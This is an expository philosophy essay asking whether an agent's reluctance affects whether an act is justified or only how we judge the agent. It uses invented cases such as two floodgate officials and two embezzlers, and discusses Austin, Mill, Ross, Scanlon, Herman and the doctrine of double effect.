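# Does an Agent's Reluctance Bear on Whether an Act Is Justified, or Only on the Agent's Character?

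## Judging an act and judging the person who does it

Moral philosophers distinguish between judging an act and judging the person who does it. An act can be right or wrong, and it is justified, or permissible, if the agent does no wrong, all things considered, in doing it. A person can deserve praise or blame for an act, and can be kind, callous or dishonest in general. These judgements often go together, but people sometimes do the right thing for shabby reasons or do harm while meaning well. Reluctance is the unwillingness or disquiet that someone feels about an act and overrides in doing it. Most people think better of someone who hates having to cause harm than of someone who enjoys it. Philosophers disagree about whether this difference in attitude can ever make an act justified for a reluctant person but not for a willing one.

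Four invented people make the disagreement concrete.

| Person | Act | Aim | Attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reluctant official | Opens a floodgate, which ruins one farm and keeps a river out of a town | To save the town | Dreads it beforehand and hates doing it |
| The glad official | Opens the same kind of gate, with the same results | To save the town | Looks forward to it and enjoys it |
| The remorseful embezzler | Steals from the pension fund she manages | To buy a bigger house | Feels remorse afterwards |
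| The remorseless embezzler | Steals the same sum from the same kind of fund | To buy a bigger house | Feels no remorse |

The comparison assumes that both officials have the same forecast, have no other gate to open, and give the farmer the same warning. The glad official has no grudge against the farmer. He wants to save the town and happens to enjoy the drama of the night. If he opened the gate out of spite, the officials would differ in motive as well as feeling, and it would be unclear which difference mattered. The embezzlement example also assumes that neither embezzler hesitated at the time of the theft.

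### Four questions

We can ask whether a person's act was justified, whether there is an excuse for it, whether the person deserves credit or blame, and what the act shows about their character. People tend to mix these questions when they call an act "wrong". Markoč (2016), in *It's Not the Thought that Counts*, separates three senses of the word. It can mean that the agent must not do the act, that others can legitimately blame the agent for it, or that the act exhibits a bad trait such as callousness. Suppose a man sticks pins in a doll of his enemy, falsely believing that this will kill the enemy. Markoč suggests that the man acts permissibly, since the pins do nothing, but deserves blame and has a character flaw. A doctor who has good grounds for a treatment that unexpectedly kills the patient deserves no blame, although the treatment was impermissible relative to the facts.

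Similarly, an act can be right even if the agent deserves no credit for it. Arpaly (2002), in *Moral Worth*, recalls Immanuel Kant's example of a grocer who charges fair prices because a reputation for honesty is good for profits. Kant was unimpressed by the motive but never denied that the grocer does the right thing. Rozeboom (2017), in *The Motives for Moral Credit*, also treats whether someone did right and whether they deserve credit for it as separable questions.

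Separable questions may still have connected answers. Oakley (1994) criticises consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, for completely separating the evaluation of acts from the evaluation of agents, and argues that the two have important conceptual connections. Asking the four questions one at a time is compatible with such connections, since it only keeps us from mistaking an answer about character for an answer about the act.

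*A Plea for Excuses* (1961), by the philosopher J. L. Austin, gives the standard statement of the difference between a justification and an excuse. Someone accused of doing something bad offers a justification when they admit the act but argue that it was good, sensible or at least permissible in the circumstances. In Austin's words, "we accept responsibility but deny that it was bad". They offer an excuse when they admit that the act was bad but do not accept full responsibility, or any, because, say, it was partly an accident or somebody nudged them. If you dropped the tea-tray, saying that an emotional storm was about to break out is a justification, while saying that there was a wasp is an excuse.

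Both officials can cite the town as their justification, and if that justification succeeds they have nothing to excuse. Neither embezzler has a justification or an excuse. Austin mentions the plea of reluctance in passing, and doubts that people who say they acted "unwillingly or reluctantly" are, in many cases, evading responsibility at all. He puts it alongside the plea of having had no choice in the circumstances. People constrained in this way have "an excuse (or justification)" but may still accept responsibility. Their defence is the constraint. Someone who says "I hated doing it" often means "I had to", and the defence then depends on whether they had to.

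Austin did not think the line between excuse and justification was always clear. A person who pleads provocation may mean that a violent impulse took over, which is an excuse, or that the injury entitled them to retaliate, which is a justification. Baron observes in *Excuses, Excuses* that both defences exculpate and that it has been hard to agree on how they differ. The legal philosopher John Gardner uses the terms differently. In *The Mark of Responsibility* (2004), he writes of people wanting their *wrongs* to have been justified, which implies that an act can be both wrong and justified. This report treats a justified act as not wrong, so it needs to flag views like Gardner's where they come up.

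### When each attitude occurs

Reluctance belongs to a family of uncomfortable attitudes that people often treat as interchangeable. They occur at different times and have different objects.

| Attitude | When | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Reluctance | Before and during the act | Unwillingness or disquiet about something one nevertheless does |
| Regret | After | The wish that things had gone otherwise, which a mere spectator can share |
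| Agent-regret | After | Bernard Williams's term for regret about something as one's own doing, even without fault |
| Remorse | After | Painful recognition of having done wrong, usually with a wish to make amends |
| Guilt | After | The painful sense of standing condemned for a particular act |

Morton, in *Cousins of Regret*, distinguishes several of these retrospective emotions by the point of view the person imagines. In regret, one imagines a well-informed judge who would have preferred a different action. In remorse, the imagined point of view centres on what the act did to a victim, and in guilt it is that of an authority who condemns. Morton also warns against relying too heavily on the labels. People can feel regret while believing that they chose correctly, as when someone wishes they had learned the saxophone in their teens but still thinks athletics was the better use of the time.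 Feeling guilty is also distinct from being guilty, since a remorseless embezzler is guilty without feeling it.

Reluctance comes early enough to shape, delay or stop an act. Remorse comes too late for that, although a person may foresee it and be reluctant partly for that reason. The officials therefore differ when they act, while the embezzlers differ only after the money is gone.

### Why reluctance is neither a motive nor an intention

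Most of the philosophical writing relevant to the two officials is about motives and intentions, and reluctance is neither. An intention is what the agent sets out to bring about, as an end or as a means. Both officials intend to keep the river out of the town by sending it somewhere else. The reluctant official also feels wretched, but her wretchedness is not part of what she intends.

According to Pendergraft's review of *Motive and Rightness* (2011), the philosopher Steven Sverdlik defines the motive of an action as the ultimate desire that explains why the action occurred, or why it has some feature. If I drink coffee because I want to be more alert, my motive is the desire to be alert. Both officials' motive for opening the gate is the desire to save the town. The reluctant official also wants to spare the farm, but that desire cannot explain why she opened the gate. Had it been stronger,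 she might have left the gate shut. Reluctance therefore differs from a motive, since it inclines the agent against the act she does.

The clause about features matters when reluctance changes how someone acts. Suppose the reluctant official waits until the last safe hour before she turns the wheel, in case the rain stops. Her wish to spare the farm now explains the delay, so by Sverdlik's definition it is a motive of that feature of her act. When reluctance changes an act in this way, the two officials have not done quite the same thing.

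### A test for relevance

In *Consequentialism, Moral Motivation and the Deontic Relevance of Motives*, Sverdlik asks whether motives are "deontically relevant", that is, whether they can affect whether an act is obligatory, wrong, or merely permissible (neither required nor forbidden). He gives the example of two women who tell the police where a fugitive is hiding, Jane out of revenge and Anita out of public spirit. Some people think that Jane acts wrongly and Anita rightly. On Sverdlik's general test, motives are relevant if two acts of the same type, done from different motives, fall into different categories *in virtue of* the difference in motive. He thinks this occasionally happens, and so disagrees with a tradition that includes John Stuart Mill.

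The test can be adapted to reluctance. Reluctance is relevant to justification if, for some type of act, an instance done reluctantly and an instance done without reluctance fall into different categories because of that difference. It is easy to find a reluctant act and a willing act that deserve different verdicts, but much harder to find a pair that deserve different verdicts because of the reluctance.

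Consequences are the most obvious source of error. Sverdlik's main example is close to a case of reluctance. One granddaughter enjoys playing cards with her grandmother, and a visit gives each of them 10 units of happiness. If she stays away, she gets 10 units elsewhere and her grandmother loses 5. Visiting therefore produces a total of 20 units, and staying away produces 5. The other granddaughter visits only out of duty, dislikes it, and cannot hide her dislike. Her visit lowers each one's happiness by 5 units, for a total of minus 10, whereas staying away again produces 5. A utilitarian, who holds that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness, must say that the willing granddaughter acts rightly in visiting and the dutiful one acts wrongly.

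But suppose that the dutiful granddaughter were a perfect actress and her grandmother enjoyed the afternoon as much as she would have with the other girl. The visit would then come to 5 units (10 for the grandmother, minus 5 for the visitor), the same as staying away, and it would no longer be wrong. It had been wrong because the grandmother was hurt. The visitor's own displeasure still counts against the visit, since a utilitarian counts it like any other. The reluctant official's misery likewise counts, very slightly, *against* opening the gate, which is hardly what people mean when they appeal to a heavy heart. Pendergraft notes a general limitation of Sverdlik's consequentialist account, which Sverdlik acknowledges. On that account, a motive that makes no difference to how anyone performs or perceives the act cannot affect whether it is right.

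The officials can also differ in how much care they take. *Halfhearted Action and Control*, a paper in the journal *Ergo*, argues that halfhearted action typically involves impaired control over what one is doing. A reluctant official might fumble the gate or open it too late, but she might also take more care than her colleague and telephone the farm twice. A reader who feels that the glad official did something wrong may be imagining that he skipped the telephone call, a lapse that isn't in the table.

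An agent's attitude can also affect how she performs an act. Austin noticed that adverbs can apply to an act in two ways. "Clumsily he trod on the snail" means that treading on it at all was clumsy, while "he trod clumsily on the snail" criticises how he did it. Similarly, "Reluctantly, she opened the gate" reports her state of mind, but "She opened the gate reluctantly" may mean that she did it slowly, with long pauses, while the water rose. A glad official who whoops in front of the farmer also insults him, and that insult can be judged separately from the flood.

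Published examples do not always separate reluctance from motive. *Thomas M. Scanlon's Critique of the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Wołk 2025) describes two pilots whom Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen uses in discussing the ethics of bombing. One bombs an ammunition factory and dreads the civilian deaths he foresees; the other, the "selfish" tactical bomber, bombs it with no concern for civilians. The label "selfish" suggests that the pilots also differ in motive, and if so, comparing them does not isolate the dread.

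Stray differences between cases can make an irrelevant factor look relevant, but Liao (2012) argues in *Intentions and Moral Permissibility* that they can also hide a factor's real relevance. Several well-known cases seem to show that a person with bad intentions can still act permissibly. Liao holds that confounding factors spoil these cases, and that intentions do matter to permissibility in cleaner ones.

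If two cases differ only in the agent's reluctance and the acts are equally justified, that still doesn't show that reluctance never matters to justification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* discusses the best-known argument from a pair of cases that differ in only one factor, by James Rachels. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath, while Jones, who had planned to do the same, finds his cousin already drowning and lets him die. Rachels argues that Smith behaves no worse than Jones, and concludes that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. Shelly Kagan replied that this assumes that a factor which matters anywhere must make a difference in every pair where it alone varies. The same reply applies to reluctance. If the glad official's act is as justified as the reluctant official's, reluctance makes no difference to whether flooding this farm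 is justified, but it might make a difference in other cases. A single such pair with different verdicts would be enough to show that reluctance can matter.

### Direct and indirect relevance

Reluctance would be *directly* relevant if it were itself part of what makes an act permissible, and not because of some further fact. It is *indirectly* relevant if it is evidence of, or causes, something else that affects whether the act is permissible. Markoč makes the same distinction for intentions, between considerations that matter derivatively and those that matter fundamentally, with no further consideration explaining why they matter.

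The philosopher T. M. Scanlon's work on intention shows how much the indirect routes can explain. *Scanlon on Intention and Permissibility* (Lillehammer, 2010) describes how he separates the deliberative question of whether one may do something from the critical question of whether the agent took the proper considerations into account in deciding. Scanlon grants that intentions sometimes bear on permissibility. They have "predictive significance", since someone who means harm is more likely to cause it. They can also matter because of a more basic requirement not to mislead people, as when a man pretends to care about a rich relative's health to get into the will. The officials' feelings could matter in both ways. The glad official's enjoyment might be a warning about what he will do with the gate tomorrow. If he told the farmer that the decision had broken his heart, he would wrong the farmer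 by lying, and his gladness would matter only because it made the statement a lie.

Lillehammer doubts that every case reduces in this way. Suppose I reveal a true and embarrassing story about you in front of your friends, purely to humiliate you. My intention is part of what makes this an act of humiliation, and anyone who understands that I humiliated you already knows what was wrong with it, so no deeper explanation seems necessary. If this is right, an attitude is most likely to bear directly on whether an act is justified when the act would not be the kind of act it is without that attitude. Opening a floodgate is not such an act, since both officials do it, and both do it to save the town.

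The two indirect routes also have different effects. When reluctance makes the official look again for another gate, it changes what she does and can change whether her act is permissible. When it is only evidence that she looked, it changes only an observer's confidence, and the act is as justified as it would have been had she looked cheerfully. The embezzler's remorse can likewise be evidence of what she understood or cared about when she took the money. Because it came after the theft, it cannot have caused any part of it, but it can cause later acts, such as repaying the money, whose rightness is a separate question.

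## Why a motive is often thought to leave the act unchanged

Mill's *Utilitarianism* (1861) contains the best-known statement of the view that a motive affects the worth of the agent but not the morality of the action. Mill wrote that someone who saves another person from drowning does what is right, whether he acts from duty or hopes for a reward. He added that someone who betrays a friend's trust commits a crime, even if he does it to help another friend to whom he owes more.

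The Rev. J. Llewelyn Davies objected with a different example of rescue from drowning. A tyrant's enemy jumps into the sea to escape him, and the tyrant pulls him out to torture him more cruelly. Davies asked whether calling that rescue a morally right action would help us think clearly.

Mill replied in a footnote to a later edition. He agreed that the tyrant acts atrociously, but denied that the tyrant differs from an ordinary rescuer only in motive. The tyrant sets out to get the man out of the water and then torture him, so the rescue is just the first step of a different act. Mill held that the morality of an action depends entirely on the intention, which is what the agent wills to do. The motive is the feeling that makes him will it, and when that feeling "makes no difference in the act", it makes none in the morality. It can still greatly change our estimate of the agent, especially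 if it indicates a settled disposition that is likely to lead to useful or hurtful acts.

By this test, the reluctant official and the glad one do the same thing. Each wills to send the river over the farm in order to keep it out of the town. The reluctant official's dread isn't a motive, since she acts despite it. If the feeling that moves someone to act doesn't affect the morality of the act, it would be odd if a feeling she acts despite did. Her dread may well show that she is the safer person to leave in charge of a floodgate, but that is a judgement about her rather than about the act.

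It is less clear why a utilitarian should separate motives from intentions as Mill does. Ridge (2002), in *Mill's Intentions and Motives*, points out that one would expect a utilitarian to treat the two alike, since either might influence the consequences. Sverdlik tentatively reconstructs an argument that Mill may have had in mind. Rightness depends on consequences, and a motive is a cause of the act, so by the time the act happens the motive is past and no longer matters. One of the two faults Sverdlik finds in this argument is that motives keep guiding an act while it is under way. A driver who wants to reach a concert on time speeds up when she is running late, and a killer who wants revenge may leave behind the wallet that a greedy killer would take. Mill's proviso about feelings that make no difference in the act already allows for this.

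The other fault matters more for reluctance. Some consequentialists, including G. E. Moore, hold that certain attitudes are good or bad in themselves, and that hating something evil is one of the good ones. The value of the attitude is then added to the value of the act's results. In Sverdlik's illustration, an act has results worth 10 and not doing it has results worth 12. A person whose motive for the act has no value should refrain, but a person whose motive is itself worth 3 should go ahead, because the motive brings the total for acting to 13.

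On Moore's view, the reluctant official's hatred of the farm's ruin is to her credit and adds a little good to the world. But this does not change the verdict on her act. The 3 units in Sverdlik's example changed the verdict only because they came with one option and not the other. The official would hate the ruin of the farm whether or not she opened the gate, and if she left it shut she would hate the ruin of the town as well. Since her good attitudes accompany both options, they favour neither. Even if a small surplus remained on one side, it could matter only if the options were nearly equal in value, and a choice between a town and one farm is not such a case. Sverdlik finds theories of this kind less plausible than those that count only happiness.

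### Whether we can choose how we feel

The Oxford philosopher W. D. Ross defended the same separation without relying on utilitarianism. In *The General Nature of What Is Right*, a chapter of his *Foundations of Ethics*, Ross (1939) considers a man who repays a debt only to avoid a lawsuit, or only to tempt his creditor into reckless speculation with the money. Ross thinks the man has still done what he ought, because he owed the money and paid it, although his doing so may have no moral worth. Ross had proposed separate words for the two things in an earlier book, whose first chapter Crisp examines paragraph by paragraph in *The Right and the Morally Good*. An "act" is the thing done, which is right or wrong. An "action" is the doing of it from a certain motive, which is morally good or bad, so doing a right act can be a morally bad action.

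Ross's main argument rests on the principle that "ought" implies "can". Someone who acts from love thinks that something would benefit a person, wants that benefit, and acts for that reason. Nobody can produce the thought or the desire just by choosing to. "I can cultivate motives", Ross writes, "but I cannot manufacture them at a moment's notice". An agent's duty is what the agent must do here and now, so it can include the act but not the motive.

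Crisp objects that I sometimes already have the good motive, and it could then be my duty to act from it. Ross answers this in his later chapter. Suppose I want to help one person and injure another, and these wishes would lead me to different acts. I ought to do the helpful act, but it is my duty because it will help, and I can't have a duty to come under the influence of a wish I already have. This answer works less well when two motives favor the same act, as when I want to visit a sick friend out of both kindness and vanity. Ross then needs the further claim that I cannot choose which motive moves me, and Crisp doubts that Ross's earlier text contains it.

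Dread is, if anything, harder to summon than a motive. The glad official cannot make himself dread the flood with five minutes to go, so on Ross's principle he has no duty to dread it that night. He may have a longer-term duty to curb his taste for emergencies, since Ross counts building a good character among our main duties.

However, this shows only that nobody has a duty to feel reluctant on the spot. It leaves open whether reluctance can be a condition of permission. A woman with poor eyesight can't improve it at will, but she can still be forbidden to drive, because she can leave the car at home. Similarly, someone could hold that an official may open the gate only if he feels reluctant. An official who feels glad can comply with that rule by leaving the gate shut.

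Ross also argued that a duty to act from the sense of duty would lead to a regress. If my duty is to do something *from the sense that it is my duty*, then the thought that motivates me is that my duty is simply to do it, which contradicts the theory. If we correct the thought to include the motive, the same problem recurs. Crisp replies that a full account of someone's duty need not match the thought that motivates her to do it. Even if Ross is right, a requirement of reluctance would not cause this regress, which arises only for the sense of duty.

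Another of Ross's observations applies better to reluctance. When people try to work out their duty, they consider things like who will benefit and what they have promised. Ross grants that it is sensible to examine one's motives too, since people who want something pleasant can talk themselves into thinking it a duty. But discovering such a wish does nothing to show that the act isn't a duty. Similarly, an official who notices that she dreads opening the gate may have a reason to recheck her forecast, but she has learned nothing about how many people live in the town.

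### The rescue argument

If a rule kept the gate shut until the official felt suitably reluctant, the town would flood. Philosophers have used cases of this kind against the idea that bad motives make acts wrong. Scanlon discusses one, from Judith Jarvis Thomson, in his half of Scanlon and Dancy's *Intention and Permissibility*. A patient is dying in great pain and wants the only drug that will relieve it, which will also kill him. His doctor dislikes him and gives him the drug, relishing the thought of his death. She has a serious moral fault, but it does not follow that she may not give the drug, or that the patient should have to wait for a doctor with better intentions.

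*Scanlon on Intentions* (2019), a set of course notes from Pomona College, describes less grim examples that Scanlon has since added. In one, a man saves another from drowning only to keep the drowning man's estate from going to an enemy. In another, a man telephones his ailing grandfather only to stop his mother nagging him to call. Both men should have had better motives, but neither the drowning man nor the grandfather would be better off if the rescuer and the grandson had done nothing.

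On this argument, if the spiteful rescue was wrong, the rescuer ought not to have carried it out. But his alternative was to leave the man in the water, which he clearly ought not to have done, so the rescue was not wrong. The glad official is in the same position, and nobody in the town would want him to wait until he felt sadder.

Defenders of the relevance of intention have resisted this. *Double-effect Reasoning Defended*, a reply to Scanlon, denies that their view tells a badly motivated person to refrain from an obligatory act. Cavanaugh, in *Anscombe, Thomson, and Double Effect*, traces part of the disagreement to the question of whether people can put themselves into moral dilemmas. If they can, a man set on rescuing from spite might do wrong whether he rescues or holds back, and his way out would be to rescue with a different aim. This is somewhat plausible for plans, since Davies's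 tyrant can pull his enemy out of the sea and drop the idea of torturing him. It is much less plausible for feelings, because the glad official has no comparable way out, so his temperament would make it impossible for him to avoid doing wrong that night.

The argument works only when holding back would itself be wrong. Suppose the rules permit but do not require an official to flood a field to protect a warehouse, and the owner of the warehouse has no claim to the protection. It is then no longer absurd to tell an official who would flood the field gladly to leave the gate shut. A different argument is needed against making reluctance a condition for justifying optional harms. That argument might start from what the condition would do for the person harmed, since the owner of the field loses the same crop whether the official is glad or reluctant.

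### Whether reluctance could make up for a weak justification

A stronger claim is that reluctance can justify a harm that would otherwise be unjustified. The obvious objection is that feeling bad would then make harm too easy to justify. Suppose that protecting the warehouse is not a good enough reason to ruin the farm. If the official's dread could justify ruining it anyway, the farmer's protection would depend on the mood of whoever was at the wheel. Likewise, an embezzler who agonised before stealing would have a better claim to the pensioners' money than one who slept well.

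Dread is easy to fake, though real dread can be awful and nobody can produce it to order. If faking were the only problem, the objection would be about proof and would disappear if we could read minds. The deeper problem is that the official's suffering does nothing for the farmer, whereas compensation at least reaches the person who bears the loss.

Appealing to one's reluctance also risks self-deception. The doctrine of double effect distinguishes intended harm from harm that is merely foreseen. In *The Doctrine of Double Effect*, Bogatyńska-Kucharska warns that people can use the doctrine to protect their self-esteem from guilt by treating the wrong they did as a side effect they only predicted. Saying "At least I hated doing it" can serve the same purpose.

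These points count against the idea that reluctance can make up for a missing reason, but not against demanding reluctance in addition to a good enough reason, which would make harm harder to justify. The rescue argument does count against this demand when the harmful act is required. When the act is optional, the demand needs positive support, which is most likely to come from theories that define right action by the character of a good agent.

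### Permissibility and meaning

If motives and feelings rarely affect the verdict on an act, we need to explain why they often seem to. Scanlon argues that people confuse the deliberative question of what one may do with the critical question of how someone decided. In his paper with Dancy, he considers someone who breaks a promise for profit. Looking back, we might say that the promise-breaker was wrong to treat his own gain as a sufficient reason. But if he had asked beforehand why he shouldn't take the more profitable course, we would have answered that he had promised, not that he would be aiming at his own benefit. The act is wrong because of the promise, which his selfish reasoning ignores.

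He makes the same point with a Prime Minister whose air force commander proposes to bomb a munitions factory. The raid will kill some civilians and probably weaken public support for the war. When the commander asks whether this is permissible, the Prime Minister would want to know about the factory, the number of deaths and the precautions. She would hardly answer that it depends on whether he would intend the civilian deaths, and it would be even stranger for her to ask whether the pilots would be sad.

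In *Moral Dimensions* (2008), Scanlon contrasts the permissibility of an act with its meaning. Permissibility depends on whether the act is allowed by a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. Meaning is the significance the act has, for the agent and for others, because of the reasons for which the agent was willing to do it. Gibbard, in *Shoulds and Shouldn’ts*, illustrates the contrast with a tyrant who spares an innocent man from torture solely for good publicity. The tyrant does what morality requires, but not for the reasons that make it required. Lillehammer's example is a Mafioso who pays for a meal just because he feels like showing off. On Scanlon's terms he acts permissibly, since he pays what he owes, but he shows the restaurant owner no respect.

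On this account, blame responds to an act's meaning. To blame someone is to judge that the reasons he acted on reveal attitudes that impair his relations with others, and to change one's own attitude to him accordingly, for example by coming to treat a friendship as an arrangement of mutual convenience. Someone can therefore deserve blame for a permissible act.

Reluctance seems to be a matter of an act's meaning. The farmer can tell from the reluctant official's dread that she saw his loss as a strong reason against what she was doing, and he might go on greeting her in the market while avoiding her colleague. But he might then learn that the glad official also gave the farm its full weight, looked for another gate, and would gladly have spared him. In that case the two acts may differ very little even in meaning, since Scanlon ties meaning to the agent's *reasons*. The remaining difference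 is in how the officials felt while acting on the same reasons.

Markoč agrees with Scanlon that intentions do not fundamentally affect permissibility, but he thinks the most prominent arguments for this view fail. They include the claims that opponents confuse two moral categories, that we can't choose our intentions, and that it is odd to consult them when deciding what to do. He thinks the best evidence for the view is that attempts to show that intentions do matter have not succeeded. By that standard, the burden of proof lies with anyone who thinks reluctance affects whether an act is justified.

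### Where attitudes do affect permissibility

Scanlon allows three kinds of case in which an agent's attitudes bear on whether an act is permissible. Lillehammer describes them as cases of prediction, expression and expectation. Reluctance can play a part in each.

In prediction cases, an attitude is a sign of what will happen. Davies's tyrant is an example, since his plans are the best guide to what will happen to the man on the beach. A glad official who knows that emergencies excite him may have reason to expect to open the gate too wide, and perhaps he should hand the wheel to a colleague. Going ahead would be wrong because of the extra danger to the farm. If the gate had only one setting, his excitement would give him no such reason to step aside.

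In expression cases, people present themselves as moved by certain reasons, as a glad official would if he claimed to be heartbroken. Pruss (2023) argues that this exception is far wider than it looks, because most acts that involve another person have an expressive side. In ordinary dealings we respect, disrespect, regard or disregard one another, and which of these we do depends partly on our intentions. This may be right about the telephone call to the farm, but it is harder to apply to the gate. It also concerns regard for the farmer more than distress on his behalf, and a cheerful man can take someone's loss fully into account.

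Expectation cases are the closest to being about an agent's feelings. In *Intention and Permissibility*, Scanlon imagines telling his troubles to a friend who seems sympathetic but privately finds them ludicrous and plans to turn them into a comic novel. It would be wrong for the friend to let Scanlon go on, because Scanlon is speaking only on the assumption that the friend is sympathetic, and the friend is taking advantage of that mistake.

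Reluctance can affect whether an act is permissible because of what other people believe about the agent's feelings. A family asks a vet who has known their old dog for years to put it down, because they want someone who will be sorry to do it. The vet has always loathed the dog and is delighted. If he goes ahead without telling them, he arguably wrongs the family, whereas a sorrowful vet would not. The difference in feeling therefore helps explain why one act is permissible and the other is not. But the delighted vet could avoid the wrong by telling the family how he feels and letting them decide. He would still be delighted, so his delight matters only because of what the family believed.

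When people say they expect a certain attitude, they may really be relying on conduct. Patients expect hospital staff not to aim at making them worse. Scanlon suggests that we can restate this expectation as a duty to treat them, which holds even when other patients need organs. Similarly, a farmer who lives below a floodgate may say he wants reluctant officials, but he is protected if officials open the gate only as a last resort, and a cheerful official can follow that rule.

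### Humiliation and the choice of ends

Lillehammer's case of humiliation is harder to fit into this scheme. To humiliate you, I tell your friends the true story of how you went out of a talent competition in the preliminary round. Lillehammer considers what Scanlon might say without treating my intention as what makes the act wrong. Scanlon might say that the intention merely reveals that I am a bully. He might say that the real wrong is that I exploit your vulnerability or exercise unacceptable control over you, but it seems a stretch to say that humiliation comes down to control. Or he might say that I leave you worse off, but you could be so used to my bullying that you no longer care and still think I had no business trying to humiliate you.

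A defender of Scanlon could also reply by changing the case. Suppose your friends are about to bet their savings on your winning the next competition, and I tell them the story to stop them, while also enjoying your embarrassment. Telling them now looks permissible. This suggests that telling the story in the original case was wrong partly because I had no good reason to weigh against your wish for privacy. The reply doesn't fully answer the case of the victim who is past caring, and some acts may be wrong because of the intention that makes them the kind of act they are.

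If so, intention sometimes matters directly, but this does not help the reluctant agent. Someone who reluctantly humiliates you because his friends expect it still humiliates you. Gladness is a more promising example, because gloating over someone's loss requires taking pleasure in it. If it is wrong to gloat over the farmer's loss, the pleasure is part of what makes it wrong. But the glad official might gloat in addition to opening the gate, and the gate would still have needed opening.

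Lillehammer also attacks the theory behind Scanlon's position, which is that permissibility applies only to options an agent can choose between. Scanlon holds that to adopt an end, a person must see something as counting in its favour, and that people can't choose what they see as a reason. So a person who does the right thing for the wrong reason still does something permissible, because the wrong reason wasn't one of the options they could choose between.

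Lillehammer has three objections to Scanlon's argument. First, people sometimes judge two ends equally reasonable, and then they seem free to choose between them. I might be undecided between humiliating you for my own gratification and doing it to teach you a lesson, and simply pick one. Lillehammer thinks Scanlon might accept this exception. Second, choosing a means also involves judging that there is enough reason to take it, so if such judgements are beyond choice, no act that someone does as a means could ever be impermissible. Third, he asks why impermissibility should require free choice at all, given that Scanlon separates impermissibility from blame.

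The second objection is the most damaging, because Scanlon needs to explain how we can choose our acts but not our ends. But even if Lillehammer is right on every point, choosing between two ends is quite unlike choosing between dread and good cheer. The official can perhaps decide whether to save the town for the sake of its people or for the sake of his career, but he can't choose his mood.

### Duties to have the right attitudes

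The philosopher Barbara Herman rejects the separation more thoroughly. She calls her target the "acts-not-motives" view, according to course notes from Pomona College on her 2015 exchange with Scanlon. On that view, motives matter when we appraise agents but hardly ever matter to whether an act is permissible. Herman thinks we have obligations to be well motivated. Such obligations would be unreasonable if motives were like moods, but she regards motives as products of reasoning and holds that people can reason as they should.

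She therefore thinks a gangster does wrong in paying for his coffee if his motives are bad enough. In another of her cases, someone forgets his promise to be somewhere but turns up there for a different reason. Her most persuasive case is an emergency room doctor who follows the rule "treat the white patients first". On his shift the most severely injured patients all happen to be white, so he treats patients in the right order. If a black patient had come in with worse injuries, he would have made that patient wait.

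The Pomona notes apply the test that if someone acted wrongly, he should have done something else. That seems to favour Scanlon, since nobody thinks that the doctor should have turned those patients away. But Herman can reply that the doctor did have an alternative, which was to treat the same patients because they were the worst injured. The notes don't decide between her and Scanlon. However, one can condemn the doctor's rule without condemning the treatment. Because he was ready to neglect the next black patient, the hospital would have every reason to remove him, but only after he had finished treating his current patient.

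Herman's argument applies only partly to reluctance. On her view, the officials could have an obligation to take the farm seriously as a reason against opening the gate, because doing so is a matter of reasoning. If the glad official never considered the farm, Herman could say that he acted wrongly even though opening the gate was the right choice. But his fault would be failing to weigh the farm. He would have met the obligation if he had weighed it properly, even without feeling a pang, and an official who felt wretched but never looked at the map would also have failed to meet it.

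*The Deontic Primacy of Actions?* (2023), an article in the *Journal of Philosophy*, gives a more abstract argument for putting attitudes first. It starts from the idea that you ought to do something only if you can do it for a reason. A driver whose brakes have failed ought to steer away from the people in the road because she can respond to the fact that they are there, but it isn't true that an avalanche ought to veer away from a village. The next premise is that acting for a reason means acting because of attitudes that respond to judgement, such as beliefs, desires and intentions. The article then argues that the status of the act and the status of those attitudes can't have independent explanations. It rejects the suggestions that the act explains the attitudes and that some third factor explains both, and concludes that people ought to do certain things because they ought to have certain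 attitudes.

The article raises a difficulty for Ross by pointing out that we can control some attitudes without being able to adopt them at will. You can't decide to believe that the earth is round, but you can respond to the evidence, so it makes sense to say that you ought to believe it. It makes no sense to say that you ought not to be tired. The article lists regret, guilt and pity among the attitudes that respond to judgement, so reluctance may well respond to judgement too, as belief does and tiredness does not. If so, the glad official might after all be open to the criticism that he *ought* to feel some reluctance.

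Still, it would not follow that he ought to leave the gate shut. The argument concerns attitudes that bring an act about, and reluctance doesn't bring about the opening of the gate. The argument also explains what people ought to do by the attitudes they *ought* to have, whatever attitudes they actually have. The officials face the same river, town and farm, so presumably they ought to have the same attitudes. If the right attitudes would lead one official to open the gate, they would lead the other to do so too.

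### Double effect and the regretful bomber

The doctrine of double effect is the best-known principle that makes permissibility depend on the agent's state of mind, so it is a natural place to look for help for the reluctant agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces it to Thomas Aquinas, who argued that one may kill an attacker in self-defence provided that one does not intend to kill him. In the traditional form that Lillehammer gives, an act with a good and a bad effect is permissible if it meets four conditions:

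- The act itself is good or at least indifferent.
- The agent does not directly intend the bad effect.
- The bad effect does not directly cause the good one.
- The good effect is important enough to outweigh the bad one.

The standard illustration compares two bomber pilots. One bombs a weapons factory and foresees that the explosions will kill patients in a nearby hospital. The other bombs a hospital so that the deaths will break the enemy's morale. *Intention, Character, and Double Effect* has both say they may be causing the deaths of innocent people but are not *trying* to kill them. Only the pilot who bombs the factory would be telling the truth.

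Suppose the pilot who bombs the hospital hates what he is doing. His plan still needs the patients to die. If they survived the first raid, he would have to go back, however sick he felt about it. The pilot who bombs the factory has no reason to return once the factory is gone, even if he is callous and would not have minded more deaths. *The Doctrine of Double Effect*, a paper on intention and the evaluation of acts, states that the terror bomber does something impermissible "despite his misgivings or regretful attitude towards the killings".

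Reluctance is easily confused with a lack of intention, because "I didn't want to hurt them" can mean either that hurting them was not part of the plan, which is what the doctrine of double effect concerns, or that it was part of the plan and the speaker disliked it. In a criticism of Scanlon that Wołk discusses in his 2025 article, Ralph Wedgwood draws a related distinction between an intention and the other elements that motivate an act, such as desires, emotions and wishes. Reluctance is one of those emotions and not part of the intention.

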